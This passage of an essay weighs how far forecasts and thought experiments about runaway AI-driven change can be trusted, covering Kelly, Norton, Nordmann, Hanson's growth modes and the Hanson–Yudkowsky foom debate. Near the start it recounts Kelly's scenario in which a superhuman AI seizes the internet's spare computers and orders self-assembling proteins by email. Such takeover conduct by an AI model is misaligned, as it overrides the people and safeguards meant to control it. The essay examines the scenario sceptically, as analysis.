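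Part of this has already happened. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. The example also shows why the technology needs a concrete definition. "A map of a mouse brain" and "an emulation of a mouse" sound similar, but an emulation also needs recordings from living animals, and no method can yet record every neuron in a mammal's brain.

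### Thinking and experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly made a general objection to this kind of forecast in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He was answering a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computers within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, and orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later, the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

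Kelly thought that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no one can find out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary facts aren't there. Finding them requires experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. Likewise, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Even a computer simulation of a cell has to be checked against real cells, and the checking can go only as fast as those cells do.

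Protein research has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, without a new experiment for each one. But it could do this only because it had learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century.

Kelly's objection rules out the two-day scenario, but it is weaker against a change that takes several years, because experiments can run side by side. Five two-year experiments take ten years if each depends on the last, however clever the researchers are, but five laboratories can finish them in two years if they are independent. Better researchers might also see that only two of the five are worth doing. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly.

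The objection also doesn't apply equally to every technology. Tsiolkovsky could show that a rocket could reach orbit without doing experiments of his own, because other people had already measured how much energy fuels release. The engineers who later built the rockets had to do a great many experiments. An estimate of how long AI workers would need to develop a technology should therefore account for how many experiments it requires, how long each takes, and how many have to wait for earlier results. Nobody can yet list the experiments needed for the assembler or the brain emulation.

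### The record of past forecasts

Supporters of exploratory engineering usually cite rockets and satellites as successes, and Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to illustrate its point. Other designs have done worse. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and use it as fuel in a fusion engine. Later calculations suggested that scooping up the gas would slow the ship more than the engine could speed it up.

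Systematic reviews avoid picking out famous successes, but they still have to select which forecasts to assess. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined a single list, the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communication did. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gave forecasts from the 1990s an average accuracy of 0.76, and also found that information technologies were easier to forecast than physical ones. The good record of computing forecasts may therefore not extend to probes and assemblers.

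The largest of these reviews found a much lower success rate. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 forecasts of ten years or more from documents that Open Philanthropy had picked for their rigour and relevance, and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as right if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the prediction and the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 35 per cent of all the forecasts were right, and 37 per cent of those about technology.

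Mullins concluded that every method of forecasting did better than random guessing, which would have been right an estimated 21 per cent of the time, but the figures don't support this. Forecasts by panels of experts were right only 17 per cent of the time once the most extreme errors were left out. The statistical test failed to show that they were worse than guessing, which is not evidence that they were better. Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, but in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* he finds its estimate for random guessing unconvincing. He also concludes more broadly that we can learn very little from past long-range forecasts, because most are vague, give no probabilities, and come with no simple forecast to compare them with.

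A forecaster's accuracy score can depend as much on who marks the forecasts as on who made them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of predictions from Wikipedia. The programmer Dan Luu marked the same list for *Futurist predictions* and got 7 per cent. Luu took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and nobody on it did well. He also found some much better forecasters, who tended to know their subjects deeply, but he picked them from memory, so they may not be typical.

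Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy judged futurists more favourably in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He chose the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, because they were famous for something other than being right, and had researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Clarke's satellites were therefore one success in a record with about as many failures as successes.

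These percentages mostly measure whether something happened by a certain date. Exploratory engineering doesn't involve predicting dates, so Tsiolkovsky's paper would have no score in Mullins's study. There is some evidence that possibility is easier to judge than timing. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In *Futurism’s Track Record*, Muehlhauser had the similar impression that past futurists judged feasibility fairly well but were often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences.

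A fairer test would start with every detailed design, famous or not, that engineers published before, say, 1960 for a machine that nobody could build yet. Reviewers could then count how many were later built, how many turned out to contain an error like Bussard's, and how many remain undecided. The last group would probably be large, because a machine can go unbuilt indefinitely without being shown to be impossible.

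## Does a thought experiment count as evidence?

A design for an unbuilt machine at least comes with calculations that a reviewer can check. Many thought experiments about runaway change offer only a story and a conclusion, and philosophers disagree about how a story could teach anyone something new about the world. Imagining an experiment, unlike running one, produces no new observations.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that imagination adds no knowledge of its own. In his view, a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story. People draw a conclusion from what they already know about the world, sometimes without noticing that they know it, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the premises and the reasoning.

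Norton's best evidence is that thought experiments come in pairs with opposite results. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor. If the rotor pushes a mass $m$ of air downward each second at speed $v$, its lift is $mv$. Suppose an engineer doubles the length of the blades and halves the speed at which they turn. The blades sweep four times the area and the air moves half as fast, so twice as much air passes each second, and the lift is

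$$2m \times \frac{v}{2} = mv,$$

the same as before. If the engineer repeats this step for ever, the rotor ends up infinitely large and motionless, yet it still lifts the helicopter. But suppose the engineer starts with a rotor that isn't turning. It has no lift, doubling its size makes no difference, and so an infinitely large one has no lift either.

The first argument works for any finite number of doublings, provided someone can make the blades, which would grow from five metres to about five kilometres after ten doublings. It fails only at the end, where it treats the limit of an infinite series as one more member of the series. People who extrapolate a technology in small, believable steps can make a similar mistake. Each step may be reasonable, but together they can produce a scenario in which the premises no longer hold.

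Norton calls thought experiments "far too malleable" to be trusted as a class. Supporters of nearly every scientific theory, including the badly wrong ones, have found thought experiments that favour it. So each one needs checking separately, by writing out its premises and looking for any that are false.

### Galileo's falling bodies

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks a few thought experiments can do more than this. His favourite is Galileo's. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannonball. The slower musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster. Aristotle's theory contradicts itself, and the natural resolution is that all bodies fall at the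 same speed.

Galileo needed no new measurements for this, but his conclusion isn't a truth of logic. Brown infers that the mind can sometimes perceive laws of nature directly, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive mathematical objects. Norton objects that people know when to distrust their eyes, for example in poor light, but have no way to tell when this other kind of perception has failed.

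Brown's own discussion gives some support to Norton. He points out that the argument wouldn't work if bodies fell according to their colour, because tying two red balls together doesn't make anything redder. Galileo therefore relied on the fact that weights add up when things are joined, which everyone knows from carrying them. The same check is useful for imagined research laboratories, because two researchers can do more work than one but aren't equivalent to one researcher who is twice as clever.

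The dispute matters less for singularity-style scenarios than for physics. Brown says only a few thought experiments give direct insight, and his examples concern laws of nature. No law of nature determines whether a toolmaking firm would outgrow its rivals. Views about that come from experience of firms, and anyone who holds one has to explain why that experience applies to the new case.

This is true of sceptics too. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), dismissed superintelligence because he thought observation was a better guide than imagination. He observed that very intelligent people don't seem to make themselves more intelligent, even if they study intelligence for a living. But this supports a conclusion about AI only if an AI would find it as hard to change its own workings as people find it to change their brains. Caplan was also reasoning about a case that nobody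 had observed, and he left out this premise, which mattered most. One of his readers denied it, because a program might have access to its own code.

### Changing the details

Dennett first used the term "intuition pump" to criticize the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. In *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett says of such thought experiments, "They're not arguments, they're stories," but he considers them useful if people handle them correctly.

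Norton would reply that a story can justify a belief only if it contains an argument. Dennett's warning is still useful, since a listener may accept the conclusion because of how someone tells the story, whatever its argument.

Dennett took his test for this from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who advised treating a thought experiment as a machine with many knobs and turning them all to see whether the conclusion still holds. In the Chinese room, the knobs include what the system is made of, how large it is, who sits inside and how fast they work. Hofstadter thought Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made readers picture far too small a program, since one able to hold a conversation would be enormous. He then misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that the change misrepresented his argument. Dennett answered that if such a tiny change could spoil the thought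 experiment, people ought to know that.

A judgment about a thought experiment is suspect if it shifts when only the wording changes, but a shift can be informative when a cause in the scenario changes. For instance, Hanson's super-city sounds less harmless if its owners can copy it overnight onto any empty field, which suggests that the original sounds absurd partly because cities are hard to copy.

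A conclusion can also stay the same under every change to a thought experiment and still be wrong. In the rotor example, the engineer can use different materials, add more blades, or triple the blades' length at each step and cut their speed to a third. The lift stays the same at every step, but the conclusion about the infinite rotor is false because every version ends with the same faulty inference.

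Dennett also held that thought experiments become less useful as they depart further from reality. This is a problem for studying runaway change, which departs very far from it. A partial remedy is to increase the speed in steps, which at least shows where the guessing starts. A manager can say from experience roughly what a laboratory would gain if its staff worked 10 per cent faster, and can make a fair guess about staff who work twice as fast. At 50 times, as in the imagined AI companies, the manager has no relevant experience.

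### From "if" to "then"

Some critics object mainly to how people use these scenarios. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology who moved from a technology that might be possible to duties that people supposedly already had. In one of his examples, if medicine could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That conditional is reasonable, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts research on ageing today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

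It is a mistake to accept "if A, then B" and then treat B as settled without showing A. Someone may be 95 per cent sure that a technology would have a certain consequence but only 5 per cent sure that the technology will exist. The chance that the technology will exist and have that consequence is then slightly less than 5 per cent. Discussing the consequence at length does not raise that chance, although it may make the technology feel more real.

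Extrapolating a trend can also obscure the "if" in a prediction. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might be as fast as natural speech by 2020.

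The forecast depends on what "a similar rate" means. If the devices gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If they became 20 times faster every four years, they would reach the speed of speech, roughly 750 letters a minute, by about 2013. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. So the minutes were too optimistic, but the goal was much less fanciful than Nordmann suggested. His doubt that anyone was learning to read thoughts was better founded, since these implants pick up the brain's commands to the muscles used in speech.

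Nordmann also attacked a passage by Bostrom, who had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann took this as a leap from "nobody can rule it out" to "it is as likely as not". But Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility of human-level AI by then, and that request looks far more reasonable now that AI writes most of the code at some leading AI companies. Nordmann's general warning is still sound, because most of the things that nobody can rule out will never happen.

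He wanted people to distinguish physical from technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, he called for scientists with the courage to draw this distinction in public, and for historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. He thought the public had handled global warming more sensibly, by first making sure the trend was real and then asking what to do about it.

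He also complained that people have only limited attention to give to ethical problems. Nordmann and Rip (2009) give an example in *Mind the gap revisited*. Ethicists were discussing privacy in the case of machines that could read people's thoughts, while few looked at deep-brain stimulation, which is already used to treat Parkinson's disease and can also alter a patient's mood and even personality.

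### Preparing for unlikely outcomes

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation was a distraction. She argued that people should work on whatever would do the most good, and that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She also thought that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave new science without ethical guidance. Nordmann and Rip answered that this kind of defence ignores opportunity costs, meaning the good that the same effort could have done elsewhere.

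Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and $10 million spent now would halve its chance of happening. The same money spent on a present problem would prevent $30 million of harm. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance, preparing for it prevents an expected $50 million of harm and is the better choice. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, preparing prevents only $5 million of expected harm, less than it costs. At 0.6 per cent, the two uses of the money are equally good.

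Roache is therefore right that a low probability doesn't settle the matter. But her argument still needs an estimate good enough to show whether the probability is above or below 0.6 per cent, and a vivid description of the disaster can't provide one. If people multiply a made-up probability by a large enough loss, they can justify preparing for almost anything.

King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, mostly agree with Nordmann, though one of their examples supports Roache's view. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, described how a doctor in 2010 might use genetic tests to choose preventive drugs for a healthy 23-year-old. Medicine was nowhere near this by 2010. Yet the project had spent 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues consider that work beneficial because it helped people write guidelines and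 laws in time. It probably helped that the ethicists dealt with immediate problems, such as whether employers and insurers could use the results of genetic tests.

Armin Grunwald accepts the complaint that ethicists can't give practical advice about a future they have made up, but he thinks people should examine such futures rather than ignore them. In his view, they should work out which parts of an imagined future rest on knowledge, which on plausible guesses and which on almost nothing before they ask whether a technology would be good or bad. He regards this as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

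Sven Ove Hansson makes a similar distinction in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*. Philosophers may use extreme examples to test a moral principle if they have reason to think it should hold in extreme conditions, but unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify when someone has to decide what to do. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School goes further, arguing that idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, never practical recommendations. That seems too strict, because if a thought experiment shows that a forecast depends on one unmeasured quantity, it is sensible to recommend measuring it.

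Nordmann's criticism is most damaging when people treat an imagined future as a prediction. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) argues that people also use imagined futures to plan, to explore alternatives and to question the assumptions behind other people's promises. People can use a scenario well for these purposes without believing that it will come true.

### Possible and probable

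A thought experiment about a future technology may show that a scenario is consistent, show that it is possible, expose a hidden premise, or give reason to think the scenario is more probable. The last requires much more support than the others.

A thought experiment can show that an idea is consistent, as von Neumann's did for self-copying machines. In the late 1940s he imagined a machine that uses a single set of plans twice. It first follows them as instructions to build a new machine, then copies them without reading them and puts the copy inside. Because the plans never have to describe themselves, the design avoids the apparent contradiction of needing plans that include plans of the plans, and so on without end. Von Neumann could show this without building anything, but he hadn't shown that an engineer could make such a machine out of metal. To show that, a designer would also have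 to use real quantities, as Tsiolkovsky did with the speed of rocket exhaust.

Thought experiments are especially good at exposing hidden premises, because writing a story requires details that a general claim leaves out. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* included a scenario, later known as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines turn the world into more of themselves. King and colleagues think it drew attention away from real problems such as toxic nanoparticles, and Drexler came to regret using the phrase. But the scenario depends on machines that copy themselves, and Drexler later concluded that manufacturing at the atomic scale doesn't need them. People could therefore ban such machines and keep the technology. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* similarly defends speculation as a way to raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

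A scenario can be consistent and physically possible without being likely. Many inventions meet both conditions, but nobody will ever build them because they would be useless, too expensive or worse than something else. A thought experiment raises the probability of a scenario only if it gives a result that would be less likely if the scenario were false.

### How far should a good story move someone?

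If a reader thinks a scenario has a 20 per cent chance of being true and then hears a persuasive story in its favour, how much should the reader raise that estimate?

Imagine 100 possible worlds that fit everything the reader knew before hearing the story. The scenario is true in 20 of them and false in 80. Suppose someone could tell a persuasive story in 90 per cent of the worlds where the scenario is true, and in 75 per cent of those where it is false. That makes 18 true worlds with a story and 60 false ones. The reader must be in one of these 78, so the chance that the scenario is true is now

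$$\frac{18}{18+60} \approx 23\%.$$

The story was convincing, but it raised the probability by only three percentage points, because people could have told one nearly as easily if the scenario were false. If a persuasive story were available in only 30 per cent of the false worlds, there would be 24 of those instead of 60, and the probability would rise to $18/42$, or about 43 per cent. The table also gives the belief the reader should have if people look for a persuasive story and can't find one:

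| Share of false worlds with a persuasive story | Belief after hearing one | Belief if nobody can find one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 23% | 9% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

In the second row, failing to find a good story for a scenario should change the reader's mind much more than finding one, because good stories are easy to find in that case.

Norton's remark about malleability and the number of people looking for persuasive stories are both reasons to think that such stories are common even for false scenarios. If each of 20 independent writers has a 10 per cent chance of finding a persuasive story for a false scenario, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Readers mostly hear about the writer who succeeded. Sceptical stories have the same weakness, since a clever writer could make a city that conquers the world sound ridiculous whether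 or not AI is dangerous.

A thought experiment is stronger evidence if its author had little freedom to choose the result. When Binder calculated how fast an automated economy could grow, he took most of his figures from government tables, and those figures might have given a doubling time of ten years instead of about one. His result therefore supports the claim that full automation would bring very fast growth. It has almost no bearing on whether full automation will happen, because his answer would have been the same either way.

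Someone whose 20 per cent already takes Good's argument into account shouldn't raise it after hearing the argument again with better examples, because that would count the same argument twice. The calculation also doesn't provide the starting figure. A reader who starts at 2 per cent and uses the figures of 90 and 30 per cent ends up at about 6 per cent, not 43. The poor record of long-range forecasts is a reason to be modest about the starting figure, but doesn't determine it.

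### Long stories and alternative routes

Forecasts of runaway change usually involve several steps. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the chance of all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%,$$

so the scenario will probably not come true. With ten such steps the chance falls to 11 per cent.

Adding details to a scenario can't make it more likely, but people tend to feel that it does, because details make a story easier to picture. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second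 group gave higher estimates, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break could come about. A writer who explains exactly how an AI company would take over the world may likewise convince more readers while describing something less likely.

Critics can misuse this arithmetic by cutting a scenario into more and more steps. Someone in 1961 could have divided a Moon landing into ten stages, given each an 80 per cent chance of success and concluded that the whole project had only about an 11 per cent chance. But the later stages should have been given higher figures. An organisation that has already built the rocket, flown crews into orbit and practised docking has shown that it has money and competent engineers, so it is much more likely to complete the next stage than it seemed at the start.

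A more general reply is that an outcome may not need the particular story that someone told about it. Clarke's communication satellites arrived without the crews he had expected to live on them. If there are three independent routes to an outcome, and each has a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.33)^3 \approx 70\%.$$

The routes have to be independent, though, and routes to runaway change often share their first step. Many require machines that can do nearly everything a skilled worker or researcher does. Suppose this first step has a 30 per cent chance, and each of the three routes then needs four more steps, each with an 80 per cent chance. If the machines arrive, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 79 per cent, which makes the overall chance about 24 per cent. More routes of this kind could not raise it above 30 per cent.

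## Can anyone reason about a transition that has not been observed?

The 30 per cent in that calculation was only an illustration. A real estimate requires a way of judging an event unlike anything on record, and most forecasting methods rely on the record. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky shows how badly such a judgement could go wrong. He imagines two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe, including the evolution of life, but have never come across an intelligent being. They are arguing about some apes that have recently begun to talk.

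The Believer expects brains that share ideas to design complicated machines within centuries, whereas evolution would need hundreds of thousands of years. The Skeptic sensibly replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that it takes millions of trials to find out whether a mutation helps. The Skeptic adds that brains have no ribosomes, so they cannot build proteins, and that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with the talking apes, so they should do 95 per cent as well at anything the apes learn to do.

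The Skeptic draws the wrong conclusion from mostly correct facts. For example, people did get hold of ribosomes, by using the ones in bacteria. Drug companies insert the gene for human insulin, and the bacteria make the insulin. Even the Believer is far too cautious, predicting that in a billion years brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in a decade. Car makers now design machines with tens of thousands of parts in less time.

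One reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, a comparison based on outward likeness instead of shared causes. Yudkowsky answered that it was one, and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wanted to counter the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds ridiculous, and the dialogue does that well. But he chose a case in which the Believer was right. If the two had argued about the first wings or the first termite colony, the Skeptic would have been right. The dialogue therefore shows that a surprise is possible, but not how probable it is.

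Hanson had a different objection. Chimpanzees fell behind because one species can't pick up another's useful genes. Among people, innovations have spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far ahead the inventors could get. So even someone who accepts the comparison has to decide whether AI projects will be more like separate species or neighbouring countries.

### Using only concepts that have worked before

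Hanson explained his approach in *Test Near, Apply Far*. People can invent theories much faster than they can check them, so he wanted them to check each theory where evidence is plentiful. For instance, a cosmologist who explains the voids between galaxies by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Hanson wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things," so people thinking about distant or unfamiliar cases should use only concepts that have already proved useful on familiar ones.

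Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have handled the arrival of human intelligence using concepts tested beforehand. Hanson replied that the answer depended on what else the imagined observers had seen, and granted that some might not have known enough "to do a decent job".

This is a large concession, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one. Nineteenth-century astronomers had tested Newton's law of gravity thoroughly on the planets they knew. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they used the law to work out where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so they predicted another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and nobody knew that until Einstein replaced it. Both predictions came from the same well-tested law, and astronomers had no way to tell beforehand which one would fail.

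Hanson's rule is likewise least reliable when a new cause is at work, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI is one. The rule has become easier to follow since 2008, when the most familiar relevant cases were firms and national economies. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so people can test ideas about bottlenecks and feedback directly on that research while it is still fairly ordinary.

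### Growth as a series of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) applied his rule to the growth of the world economy. He looked for the simplest set of curves that would fit estimates of world output over the past two million years, and found that three periods of exponential growth were enough. He added an earlier period in which the largest animal brains grew exponentially.

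| What grew | Doubling time | Faster than the previous period by |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the economy's doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year.

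The curves contain no information about AI. Hanson used a separate argument, about the world's worst investment, to pick machines that replace human labour as the most likely cause. He took only the size of the jump and a rough date from history. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he counted nine doublings of the economy in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. On that pattern, the next transition is already overdue. Brains doubled in size 16 times, and if the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, the transition comes around 2075.

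In the same article he started from the present doubling time of about 15 years, assumed a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would double in a week to a month. His figures give three weeks to three months. He seems to have kept the forecast that follows from a doubling time of 6.3 years.

That figure of 6.3 years is odd because the world economy has never grown so fast. It comes from a formula in which the industrial era takes over very gradually and is only half established by 2020. Under this formula, growth should still have been speeding up, and world output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000. It took about 19 years, according to the figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

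### How many transitions were there?

Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together. Its average error is 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model he preferred, so there is little reason to choose one over the other on fit. The simpler model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, which cut the doubling time to 58 years and then to 15. If a future transition could resemble one of those steps, the next doubling time might be anything from about three weeks to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, which would astonish economists but still be slow enough for people to follow what was going on.

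Hanson's own test also favours the simpler model. He fitted both models to data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth in the twentieth century. World output actually grew 37-fold. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that such models predict dates less accurately than growth rates.

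The series has only two figures from before 10,000 BC, both rough population estimates, so the doubling time for hunters depends almost entirely on them.

Even if we accept the three speed-ups, they can't support a forecast as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If they and the next one all come from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size, so there is a 50 per cent chance that it will lie outside the range of the other three. If we leave out brains, which are not an economy, only two speed-ups remain and the chance rises to two in three. Hanson was suitably cautious about this. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, he put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

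Hanson's forecast also changed considerably in its early years. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the message that first announced the idea, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The summary of the final version, Hanson (1998), *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, estimates it in days but says that history only "weakly suggests" this.

Other researchers count the transitions differently. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* counts a transition as abrupt if world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC, so by this test the industrial revolution was not abrupt. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds breaks in productivity growth around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and between these dates productivity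 rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across many countries and periods. Total output also depends on the number of workers and machines, but if productivity grows this way, Hanson's constant doubling times are at best an approximation.

Roodman fits a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC instead of dividing history into separate periods. He uses the growth equation for self-improving AI, with output in place of ability. His best estimate of the exponent $r$ is 1.55, which makes each doubling take about 68 per cent as long as the one before. On this curve, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as what he calls "gentle undulations", and output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047.

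Such a forecast has failed before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 2026 the world had a little over eight billion people. Population growth had slowed since the 1960s because richer families have fewer children, which the curve didn't account for. Roodman doesn't expect the economy to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it might grow enormously or collapse. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he points out that earlier slowdowns in growth each ended in a burst of innovation, but says it is "impossible to be sure" whether the recent slowdown will.

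Roodman also found evidence against his own curve. When he fitted it only to data from before 1700, it implied only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He acknowledged that growth may therefore have come in bursts, in a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel doubted that any equation with a few constants could describe ten thousand years of such varied history, and thought "we may in fact just be very ignorant".

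Two careful people can thus take an outside view of the same economy and disagree about whether transitions exist. They have even more reference classes to choose from if the class need not be economic. Yudkowsky complained about this freedom in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the source of the phrase "reference class tennis". One critic had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true by his count. Hanson had put it in the class of growth transitions and concluded that another was likely within a century. Hanson replied under the post that inside and outside views differ only by degree, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

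Patterns drawn from three or four events are poorly grounded, however natural they look. In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson noticed that hunters lived in bands of about 30, farmers in villages of about a thousand and industrial people in cities of about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before, so the next era would have communities of a trillion. The era after that would have communities of a trillion trillion, which requires far more growth than his other pattern allows. He admitted that the patterns would have to break down at some point.

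### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky preferred to start from causes, but in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) he argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before launch because they could predict every part of the problem precisely. He called this the strong inside view. The outside view does better on problems such as estimating how long a building project will take, because there are many past cases with similar causes and people who reason from their own plans are usually too optimistic.

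He thought neither method would work when the underlying causes change. People can then use only the weak inside view, which means working out roughly what the new causes would do and drawing loose conclusions where nearly all the considerations point the same way. In his example, better-designed minds that think a million times faster take over from human engineers. He thought technological progress ought to speed up, but he wouldn't say by how much, or whether it would still follow an exponential curve. It might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop.

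The conclusion is hard to dispute because "faster" covers both a temporary doubling and an explosion. Which one happens depends on quantities such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, and this method can't estimate those quantities. Yet Yudkowsky went on to expect a foom. Hanson said he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Loose reasoning about causes can't easily justify either number.

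The method also has no track record. Yudkowsky tried to think of a historical case in which it had conflicted with trend extrapolation, and couldn't. He wrote that if he had watched the first molecule that could copy itself, he might have expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop there. Both he and Hanson admitted that their methods might have missed the kind of event they were arguing about.

His forecasts from December 2008 now provide a small test. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, using huge amounts of hardware, while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. He wrote that this outcome would count against him "to some degree", and it fairly describes how AI developed over the next fifteen years or so. He did better in rejecting a future in which many narrow AI systems each do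 one human job. He thought that doing even one such job well takes machinery that could learn many others, and the leading models of 2026 are generalists.

He also ruled out an AI that developers push past the level of a very smart person and that keeps improving smoothly but never understands its own workings well enough to take off. That forecast has not been settled, and it is the one that matters most for the singularity.

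### What a billion experts could do

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that people can say something useful about what comes after the transition, but Vinge doubted it. In his essay on the *Technological Singularity*, he described science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even a civilisation that spanned a few planets seemed to belong to beings they could not imagine.

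Predicting exactly what a cleverer mind would do requires being just as clever. Epoch AI compares this to a beginner at chess trying to predict a grandmaster's moves. However, the beginner can predict quite confidently who will win.

In response to Vinge's problem, Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AI systems that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work, rather than trying to model superhuman minds. If someone can show that these systems could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems surely could too. Economists already argue like this when they ask how fast the economy would grow if AI merely matched human workers.

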